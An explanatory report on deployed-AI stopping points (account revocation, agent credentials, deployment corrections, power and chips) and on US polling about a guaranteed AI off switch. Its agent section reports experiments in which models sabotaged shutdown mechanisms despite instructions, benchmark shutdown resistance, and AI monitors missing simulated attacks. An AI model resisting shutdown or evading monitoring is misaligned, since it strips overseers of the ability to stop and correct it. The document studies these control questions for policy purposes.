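# Public Beliefs About Switching Off AI and the Controls That Exist in Deployment

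## How a deployed AI system runs and where it can be stopped

An off switch for artificial intelligence, or kill switch, is any guaranteed way to stop an AI system. The term doesn't specify what exactly would be switched off, by what mechanism, by whom or how quickly. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have an off switch, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The poll didn't specify a mechanism either.

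A deployed AI system can be stopped at many points, from one customer's account to the electricity supply of a data center, and users can't see most of them. The easiest way to find these points is to follow a single request through the system, then a longer job.

### One request to a hosted model

A stored model is a file containing the model weights, the enormous set of numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. People rarely use a model on its own. They usually use an AI system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters.

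When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the app sends the text to an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. Servers check which account sent the request and whether that account is within its limits, and a filter may scan the text for signs of misuse. The request then goes to a machine, or a group of machines, with a copy of the weights in memory. Many copies run at once, and it doesn't matter to the user which one answers. The copy generates the reply piece by piece, a second filter may check it, and the text is sent back to the phone. The weights never leave the servers. A model that people reach this way, on machines its developer controls or rents, is called a hosted model.

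The developer can stop something at nearly every step. It can close an account, after which the API rejects that customer's requests but still serves everyone else. Access revocation means cutting off an account, a group of users or everyone from a hosted model. The developer can also leave the account open and remove a capability, for instance by filtering out a kind of answer or disabling web browsing. It can withdraw one model version and send the traffic to an older one. Or it can refuse all requests, which ends public inference but leaves the weights on the disks. These are changes to software or settings, so they can often reach the servers within minutes, although noticing a problem and agreeing to act on it usually takes longer.

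*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the documentation of four large providers (Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) and finds parts of an off-switch procedure for inference at all of them. Under Anthropic's usage policy, a Safeguards Team can slow, then suspend, then terminate an account. OpenAI retires old models with email notice and a transition period, so this kind of withdrawal is deliberately slow. Ansari's definition of an off-switch for inference also includes terminating a whole platform under catastrophic conditions, which none of the company procedures in the paper covers.

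A deployed AI system runs on many machines, which is the main way it differs from the popular image of a single one. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company serves its Claude models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three makes of chip. There is "no single plug to pull," as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. A single company can still withdraw such a product, provided the cloud firms that offer it cooperate.

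Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, and modify it as they please. There is no API check between the user and the model, and the developer has no account to close. Ansari adds that a copy running on someone's own computer has no shared monitoring either.

### An agent at work for an afternoon

An agent is a model set up to take actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. A firm might give an agent an afternoon to clear a backlog of invoices, which involves reading them, correcting entries in a database, writing to suppliers and scheduling payments. A program on the firm's own server, or on a rented one, runs the job. The program sends the model a description of the task, the model sends back a proposed step, and the program carries it out and reports the result. This loop may repeat several hundred times in the afternoon.

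In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) emphasizes the division between the model and the program. A model asked to send an email only produces a request. The program sends the email, using the credentials (passwords and digital keys) it holds for a mail account. The two usually run on different firms' servers. If the model developer's servers stop responding, the program keeps running and may still be carrying out instructions. If the firm shuts down the program, the model continues to serve everyone else, and somebody can restart the program on another machine. If an administrator blocks one tool, the program may retry or find another way to do the task.

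Perez counts six places where someone can halt a running agent, but none of the parties involved can stop the whole system alone. The model's provider controls the generation of new output and the servers on which the model runs. The firm that deploys the agent controls its connections to tools and, alone or with a cloud company, the server that runs the agent's program. A chip maker or regulator might have some control over the underlying processors, and a utility or the data center controls the power supply.

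For the firm with the invoices, revoking the credentials is probably the best option. Perez observes that the program is conventional software and that conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a product based on this idea. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

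Telling the model to stop is a weaker control. Perez reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Most models resisted more when this instruction was moved from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over user messages. These experiments used artificial setups. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, in which resistance to shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misalignment, at roughly 16%. Results like these add to concern about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend and they cannot readily stop it.

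Firms also try to limit damage before anyone has to stop an agent. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent's actions can reach. The invoice agent, for example, could edit a copy of the database in a sandbox without changing the original. Ansari found that OpenAI supplies a ready-made sandbox, while the other three providers mostly publish guidance and leave customers to build their own.

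Monitoring means checking a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of misuse or misbehavior. How quickly an agent is stopped usually depends on monitoring, since nobody halts an agent that seems to be doing its job. Axios reports that an AI monitor at OpenAI follows agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would avoid this delay. The invoice agent, for example, could schedule many payments in half an hour. Monitors also miss some attacks. Anthropic tested its own monitor in ten trials on the same 40 simulated attacks, and it missed 20 of them in every trial and caught only eight in every trial.

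### Three layers of control

Policy researchers sort the ways to stop or restrict an AI system into three layers, which the AI Policy Institute described alongside its survey result. Upstream controls govern access to the specialized chips that train and run powerful models, through licensing or through attestation, a technical check on what a chip is and how its owner has configured it. Midstream controls act on the deployed model by revoking API access, restricting capabilities or applying graduated steps short of full shutdown. Downstream controls govern data centers' power, network and physical access.

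Midstream steps can target one user or one function, whereas cutting the power to a data center stops everything in it, including other customers' work. Perez warns that a power cut may also destroy logs that investigators would want. Export rules on chips are weak in an emergency because they restrict who may acquire processors but do not govern the operation of those already installed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a switch inside the chip, mainly to counter theft and diversion to places with little oversight, but the paper calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward method.

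Pulling the plug, then, is a downstream idea. The procedures that Ansari found in the providers' documents are midstream ones.

### The ladder of deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) supplied much of the vocabulary for midstream control in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They drew on how computer-security teams respond to incidents. They argued that developers need ways to pull back a model already in use, because tests before release will miss some dangers and people may later find ways to make the model more capable than it was when tested. A deployment correction is any step that pulls a model back, from blocking one account to full shutdown. They sort these steps into five groups, roughly from mild to severe.

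| Correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular users or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in at once, stop customers from training it further, limit its autonomy |
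| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes applications, limit the tools the model can use, offer a narrower model |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, cut power to the machines that host it, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates the list as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine, so a company need not apply them one at a time. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company that caps prompts per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services.

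Intermediate measures exist because full shutdown is so disruptive. It breaks whatever customers have built on the model, which in some industries could lead to deaths, and it may drive customers to a competitor. A company with no other option will hesitate. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been around long enough for much to depend on it. They also worry about response speed. In 2012 a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, faster than a committee could meet. So they suggest that some corrections should trigger automatically, although a badly set threshold could then take a model away from its users unnecessarily.

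The scheme depends on the developer still controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. Where a partner company holds a copy of the weights, they want the developer to require the partner to carry out corrections too. Most large deployments, including those of models that anyone can download, run on cloud companies' machines, so a cloud company could help trace a harmful deployment and shut it down, but not one running on a home computer.

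### Three things that stopping can mean

"Stopping" an AI system can mean ending its computation, preventing anyone from restarting it elsewhere, or correcting what it did. A control can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

The most familiar way to switch off an AI system is to end its computation. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), this is relatively simple technically if the system is contained in data centers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one instance of an AI stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can interrupt them as well. According to the paper, isolation, monitoring and coordinated authority can preserve the ability to intervene, but someone has to check these measures against the whole process, including the parts that keep running.

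Whether a stopped model can be restarted depends mostly on who has a copy. If a developer deletes a hosted model's weights and nobody else has the file, the model cannot be restarted. If the weights were stolen or published, the other copies will keep running even if the developer powers off every machine it owns. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a system that has spread across personal computers would be much harder to halt. The same problem can occur on a small scale when a banned user opens a new account, or when the firm's invoice program restarts from its saved files on a different server.

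Halting a system at any of Perez's six sites does not recall messages or payments it has already sent. That requires rollback, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes as voiding or undoing an agent's actions, such as mistaken financial transactions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Some effects cannot be reversed. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and shared it widely. Even if the developer disables the account immediately, containment has failed.

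### When a simple picture is good enough

A lay mental model is the simplified picture a non-specialist uses to reason about how a system works and how someone could stop it. It can leave out nearly everything and still be useful, as in Perez's example of the emergency button on an escalator. The hazard is easy to see, stopping is generally safe, and a passenger doesn't need to know anything about the motor.

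A person who believes that a company can just turn its chatbot off is right that the company could withdraw it, even though the belief leaves out the API, the many copies and the cloud contracts. The same belief would mislead a legislator who counted on recalling an open-weight model after publication, or a firm whose agent had already paid the wrong suppliers. The German broadcaster DW has told its readers that a kill switch would mean disabling or throttling a number of technical processes, and that no physical switch is involved. This describes the machinery better, but it doesn't change the answer for a voter who only wants to know whether a company can take its own chatbot offline.

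## The 2026 survey in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch

The 86% figure comes from one item in a long AI policy questionnaire that the AI Policy Institute gave to 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. The institute weighted the answers to match targets for gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to anyone who failed an attention check. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

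The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports responses to the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Among respondents, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure.

Agreement varied little by party, at 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans. It was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 74%. That age group may contain only about 200 people, so its figure could be off by about eight points, but even then a clear majority agreed.

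Two companion statements drew nearly as much agreement. In one, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. This item combines two claims, so a voter who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately. In the other, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

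The off-switch item named no mechanism, so people could have given the same answer whether they pictured a red button, a company closing accounts or a data center being shut down. It also didn't specify who must be able to stop which systems, or how fast, which any law on the subject, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, has to settle. Taken literally, the word "guaranteed" would rule out publishing the weights of the most powerful models, which few respondents can have had in mind, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

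### How far the sample and the wording matter

A margin of error covers only chance variation in a random sample, and opt-in panels are not random samples. People who sign up for online surveys may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't fix. The AI Policy Institute checked its method in 2023 by commissioning the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and reports that the results were close. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so this check is limited.

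Two polls with random samples are more reassuring. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of 1,397 adults interviewed by telephone in March said much the same. Neither poll included a question about an off switch, but the general demand for more control of AI clearly isn't a product of web panels.

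The wording is a bigger problem, because people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence. Researchers usually check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement. The published results contain only one version of the off-switch item, so nobody knows how much acquiescence added to the 86%.

The item also mentions no downside, so disagreeing would have meant rejecting a safety feature that seemed to have none. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a full shutdown breaks whatever customers have built on a model. The order of the items may also have increased agreement. In the toplines, the off-switch item comes two places after the statement about "a serious risk of losing control". If respondents saw the items in that order, they had just read about the danger that a switch would address.

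Most of the other policy items came with a counterargument or a rival policy, so readers can compare question formats within the same survey.

| Item | Format | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | Agree or disagree, no arguments | 86% | 6% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Agree or disagree, no arguments | 84% | 7% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | Agree or disagree, no arguments | 82% | 8% |
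| Safety standards rather than no regulation | Choice between two policies | 78% | 8% |
| Safety tests before release | Support or oppose, with arguments from both sides | 71% | 13% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | Support or oppose, with arguments from both sides | 70% | 14% |
| Whistleblower protection | Support or oppose, with arguments from both sides | 69% | 14% |
| Safety standards rather than a ban | Choice between two policies | 66% | 21% |
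| Export controls | Support or oppose, with arguments from both sides | 64% | 16% |
| A ban rather than no regulation | Choice between two policies | 63% | 17% |

The three statements without arguments have the three highest figures. That could be because they are the most popular ideas, or because nothing in the wording gave people a reason to object. The results are consistent with both explanations, so the 86% and 70% figures don't show that voters prefer an off switch to better cybersecurity.

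A rough calculation suggests that most voters would still want an off switch if the question were worded more toughly. Across eight questions about federal oversight, the AI Policy Institute found support ranging from 59% to 78%, although those questions differed in substance as well as wording. If tougher wording lowered support for the off switch by the same 19 points, it would fall to about two-thirds.

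Another poll question, from September 2026, did include a drawback, and 86% of adults still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But many Americans wouldn't see slower development as a drawback. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A harder test would be a question with a drawback for the respondent, such as losing without notice a service that their employer or hospital relies on.

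### What voters chose when they had alternatives

Support for the ban in the table depended heavily on the alternative. The ban would have made it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The description of the ban was essentially the same in both cases. Many of the 63% evidently wanted some kind of rule and chose the only one offered. The AI Policy Institute likewise interprets its result more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition.

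The institute didn't test the off switch the same way, so it's unknown whether voters would prefer it to close monitoring of AI systems combined with a power to suspend accounts. The safety standards that beat both alternatives would have required guardrails against AI "evading human control", so some people may have thought the standards already included an off switch.

Majorities in both parties also supported cybersecurity requirements for developers, including 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. The question presented the requirements as a way to keep foreign governments from obtaining American technology, which may explain why more Republicans supported them. They also matter for switching off a model, because someone who stole its weights could keep it running. Whistleblower protection for AI company employees who report safety risks to the government had the support of 70% of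 Republicans and 68% of Democrats. Supporters argue that employees are often the only people who know about such risks.

The public doesn't seem indifferent to controls that lack a memorable name, but pollsters ask about them less. The June survey had no questions about cutting off a user's access, confining agents or checking what deployed models do.

### The sponsor's interest

The AI Policy Institute is a nonprofit that describes its research and polling as independent, but it has allies who want legislation. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), published by the institute, quotes Mark Beall, head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, who cites "our polling" and says "we need AI legislation now". The institute put the off-switch result on the front page of its June report and described it as the share of voters who "want" a switch, which is slightly stronger than saying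 they agree there should be one.

None of this makes the figure false. The institute published every question in full, so outsiders can criticize the wording. A sponsor with a stake in the results has more influence over which items include a counterargument than over the arithmetic, and in this survey the items about human control included none.

The idea also appears in advice to campaigners. Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI risk in August 2026 and recommended a narrative for people who favor safety rules. The narrative proposes that companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. The switch is one item in a longer list, so its separate effect can't be determined from the test. Still, some of the appeal may come from the phrase itself, and a poll using the same phrase would measure that appeal along with any considered view about policy.

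### Who should be in charge

Agreement is weaker on who should run the controls. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a nationally weighted survey of 2,000 US adults that the research organization RAND carried out in March and April 2025. In one question, respondents rated how important it is for a responsible body, such as the government or a nonprofit, to monitor and oversee AI systems that match or surpass human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. "Monitor" here means something closer to general supervision than to checking a model's inputs and outputs.

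The next question was whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", ahead of the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and "no oversight necessary".

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to say. This is plausible, because the list had no "don't know" option. But anyone who distrusted every candidate would also have had to choose "none of the above", and the two groups can't be separated in the survey data. Among respondents who picked a candidate, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership. Respondents who considered monitoring more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms.

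Private firms operate most of the existing controls on AI, yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% of adults would generally give the government the final say and 16% the companies. In the same June poll of 1,690 adults, 80% favored letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

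Verasight's question covered only blocking a release, which is easier than stopping a system that people already use. A government that wanted to stop a hosted model would have to act through the company, its cloud providers or the power supply. A voter who wants a guaranteed switch but doesn't want the company to control it needs a way for someone else to make the company use its controls, and that mostly doesn't exist yet.

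### Fear of losing control

Several polls from the fall of 2026 measured worry about powerful AI rather than support for an off switch. In one, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Given two options, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

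The alternatives probably shaped this result too. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options about the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The wording and samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but support for stopping seems to shrink when slowing down is an option, much as support for the ban did in June.

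A pause in development differs from an off switch because it would prevent companies from building the next model but leave the current ones running.

The AP-NORC poll dealt more directly with control. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Like the off-switch item, this question measures what people want, not whether they think AI is under human control now.

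In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A switch that stops a disobedient system would address the second, less common concern. Closing accounts and monitoring requests are usually more relevant to misuse by people, but pollsters have hardly asked about either.

### Wanting a switch and believing that one exists

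No good survey measures how many people believe that AI systems have an off switch. The 86% figure doesn't measure this, because people can agree that there should be a switch whether or not they think one exists. One voter may agree because he thinks companies have no way to stop their models and wants the law to make them build one. Another may agree because she assumes that every computer has a switch and sees no reason to remove it. The first voter would consider a bill requiring an off switch urgent, while the second might wonder what it was for.

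The nearest measure is a poll question about the future. Android Central's *poll shows most americans think ai will destroy humanity one day* reports that 63% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore". In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 24% of them called both outcomes likely. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can consider each outcome "somewhat likely", but they suggest that many people agree with whatever prediction they are shown. The 63% figure therefore may not show widespread disbelief in a lasting off switch.

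A Fox News poll, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), gives the opposite impression, with 79% confident that they control technology and 20% feeling that technology controls them. The question was about technology in general, at present, so someone could feel in charge of a phone and still expect to see an uncontrollable AI in 20 years. Neither answer shows whether that person thinks a company could take its chatbot offline tomorrow.

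Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) did include a question about shutdown. It reports interviews with 2,000 US adults in the fall of 2025, conducted for a project of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollsters gave respondents a list of abilities and asked whether AI already had each one, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. Just under half knew that AI can already deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown.

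The question was about whether a model can try to resist being switched off, not whether the attempt would work. Schlatter and colleagues found resistance in artificial setups, and the developer of a hosted chatbot can still withdraw it. A respondent who answered "never" was wrong about the experiments but might still have understood who controls an ordinary chatbot. Respondents could also answer "not sure", so those who missed the right answer did not necessarily believe that AI never resists being switched off.

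In the same survey, knowledge of AI and worry about it seemed to go together. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how many of 16 abilities they judged correctly. Among the high scorers, 77% considered "AI systems becoming impossible to control" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the low scorers. Learning more about AI may make people less confident that someone can stop it, but the groups also differed in age, education and income, so the survey can't establish that knowledge caused the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of the whole sample wanted superhuman AI to wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never to be built.

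Asking people how well they understand AI wouldn't solve the problem. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 claimed to understand the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to pick one answer or the other. Among daily users, 82% claimed to understand the basics, but the average score was 49%. Many people probably have no settled belief about how an AI system could be stopped until a pollster asks them.

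### Questions that would measure the belief

A survey of the belief would have to ask about particular systems and people, because the right answer differs from case to case. It could include questions like these.

| Possible question | Answer for current systems |
|---|---|
| A company runs a chatbot on servers it controls. Could it stop the chatbot for everyone if it wanted to? | Yes, with the help of any cloud firms that also offer it |
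| A company publishes a model for anyone to download, then finds that it is dangerous. Could the company switch off the copies people already have? | No |
| Would cutting the power to one data center stop a chatbot that runs in several? | No, although it might slow the service |
| An AI agent has paid the wrong suppliers. Would switching it off return the money? | No |

Each question needs a "don't know" option, and a follow-up about how sure the respondent is would help separate beliefs from guesses. It would also be useful to ask who could stop the AI, with the developer, the government, the power company and nobody among the choices. Someone who answers the first question correctly and the second incorrectly understands hosted models but wrongly assumes that open-weight ones work the same way. A general question about whether AI "can be switched off" would not reveal this mistake.

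These questions should come before any mention of an off switch, because mentioning one might suggest that it exists. The pollster could then ask whether respondents want a guaranteed switch and compare the answers of people who think companies already have one with the answers of those who don't. To test for acquiescence, half the sample could get the reverse statement, that a guaranteed off switch is unnecessary. To test how firm support is, some respondents could first read about the harm a shutdown could do to hospitals and businesses that depend on the system, and others could choose between an off switch and stricter monitoring.

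All of the surveys above sampled Americans, so surveys in other countries would also be useful. In any country, the most informative question might be an open one asked at the start: "If an AI system became dangerous, how would someone stop it?" People would have to describe a mechanism in their own words before the pollster had suggested one, such as an off switch.

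## Pulling the plug: how people picture it and what control of power and chips could do

People who have never thought about how to stop an AI system will probably imagine it based on what they think AI is. Anyone can unplug a machine, but stopping something like a person or an animal is less simple. Studies of what people compare AI to therefore give indirect evidence about how they picture stopping it. Politicians' remarks are more direct evidence, but they come from very few people.

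### What people compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from Americans in 12 monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each sample closely matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants completed a sentence beginning "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers told them there were no wrong answers and that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking.

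The team discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, leaving 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped these by meaning, and the researchers discussed and merged the groups until 20 remained. The most common were a tool (such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife), a brain and a search engine, each with roughly a tenth of the answers.

The table below combines some of the 20 groups and, for each, adds a guess about how someone with that view of AI might expect to stop it. These are guesses because the question was about how AI works.

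| Comparison | Share of answers | How one might expect to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, search engine, computer or library | 32% | Switch it off or stop using it |
| Assistant, teacher or friend | 13% | Ask it to stop, or dismiss it |
| Brain | 10% | Unclear |
| Robot | 8% | Switch it off, unless it resists |
| Genie, god or figure from folklore | 6% | Perhaps nobody can |
| Child or animal | 5% | Train it or restrain it |
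| Lifeform, such as a plant or an ecosystem | 2% | Contain it before it spreads |

If these guesses are about right, the largest group of answers fits the idea of pulling a plug. One participant compared AI to a very smart calculator that "still needs input". But most people who think of AI as a search engine have never wondered how anyone would shut down Google, so they may make the comparison without having any belief about stopping AI.

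Of the 20 descriptions, only the one for the lifeform group mentions control. Cheng and colleagues describe this group as things that grow, "potentially beyond human control", though the answers they print from it, about a plant and a tree of knowledge, are mild. Some participants who compared AI to animals were warier. One called it a tame wolf with the potential to be dangerous, and another compared it to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite.

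Over the study period, participants became more likely to describe AI as an assistant, a teacher, a friend or a robot, and less likely to describe it as a computer or a search engine. The share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34%. This might make it less natural to picture pulling the plug on AI, since people don't usually think of switching off an assistant. The data end in August 2024, before most people had heard of AI agents.

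The study is mainly about attitudes. Its metaphors and the perceptions behind them accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI, and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it. The study does not measure whether people think someone could stop an AI system.

Metaphors can still affect which policies people favor. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more inclined to favor rehabilitation over punishment than people who read about it as a beast preying on the city. A similar experiment could describe the same AI incident to one group as a machine fault and to another as an escape, then ask both groups which controls they want.

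### Belief in AI minds

Some people think AI systems already have minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three nationally representative surveys of 3,500 US adults in total. The first took place in late 2021, and the other two in the spring and summer of 2023. Nobody could take more than one survey, so changes in the results don't come from people getting used to the questions.

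In 2023, one in five adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. Moral concern for AI and the feeling of being threatened by it had both risen since 2021. Banning AI smarter than humans had 63% support, and banning sentient AI had 69%.

The bans are about what companies may build, so support for them doesn't show whether people think existing systems can be stopped. Perceiving a mind in AI could affect views on stopping it in two ways. Psychologists distinguish between agency, which includes self-control and memory, and experience, which includes pain and hunger. People who attribute agency to an AI may expect it to anticipate being switched off and prevent it, while those who think it has experiences may believe that switching it off is possible but wrong.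 In the same surveys, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, so many people could hold the second view if AI systems ever seemed sentient.

People's stated beliefs about AI minds may not match how they treat AI. Anthis and colleagues review research going back to the 1990s in which people applied social habits such as politeness to computers without consciously believing the computers were like people. A user who says "please" to a chatbot may still think of it as a program on a server.

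### The president's "little gear"

President Trump has spoken about stopping AI more than once. On April 15, 2026, Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business asked him about reports that criminals might use an Anthropic model to break into banks, then asked whether there should be "a kill switch for some of these AI agents". He replied "There should be" and immediately moved on to America's lead over China, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026).

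By September Trump was more confident. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," he said in a clip that the liberal commentator David Pakman aired, according to Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026). He imagined using the gear to stop a robot he disliked, "boom".

The off-switch polls can't distinguish between the belief that a kill switch should exist, which was the view expressed in April, and the belief that one always will, which was the view expressed in September.

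Pakman objected that Trump's gear would be a fine answer for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for potentially superhuman AI. Axios took the remark as a hint at the layered defenses that AI companies are developing. That reading seems too generous, because those defenses depend on detecting suspicious behavior and cutting off an agent's resources, while Trump described a robot with a mechanical part. He had a point about actual robots, since industrial robots do have emergency stop buttons.

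He described another kind of control in a social media post that month. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports that he called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This describes how someone could stop a hosted model better than the gear does, because the companies have the technical controls and the government can put pressure on them. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when its order took two Claude models offline.

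The phrase "kill switch" is popular partly because people with opposite policies can use it. Trump believed there was an easy way to stop AI and also opposed slowing it. *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'* (Nair, 2026) reports that he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a live panel, called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and warned that slowing down could benefit China. A campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, used his April answer to argue for more control. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called the president "exactly right" and asked for an off switch in the hardware (*FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

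### "Just unplug it" and "it cannot be stopped"

The belief that someone could just unplug a dangerous AI rests on a sound premise. AI runs on computers that need electricity, in buildings that people own. Even a brilliant program can't run on a machine without power. But unplugging an AI works only if someone notices the danger in time, knows which machines to unplug and is willing to do it.

People who believe that nobody could stop an advanced AI usually imagine a system smarter than its operators, which would foresee the attempt, copy itself elsewhere, or lock them out. Researchers at Anthropic have also warned that AI systems acting outside human control could destroy humanity, and Axios notes that nobody yet knows whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. The argument that nobody could stop such a system depends on abilities and access that current models may lack.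 In artificial test settings, some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, but rewriting a shutdown script doesn't give a model control of its power supply.

Films have made both beliefs familiar. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL locks an astronaut out of his ship, but he climbs back in and disconnects it by hand. In *Terminator 2*, the military computer Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Skynet seems to be the more common reference, and Cheng and colleagues found the Terminator among the robot metaphors.

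In another version of the second belief, people could stop the AI but depend on it too much to do so. Anthis and colleagues mention two stories about humans losing their agency in this way. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), a machine provides everything people need, and they die when it breaks down. In the film *WALL-E*, the passengers of a spaceship let machines run their lives, although the captain eventually turns off the autopilot with a switch. Dependence is probably a more immediate obstacle than a hostile computer, because suddenly losing some AI services would already harm businesses and hospitals.

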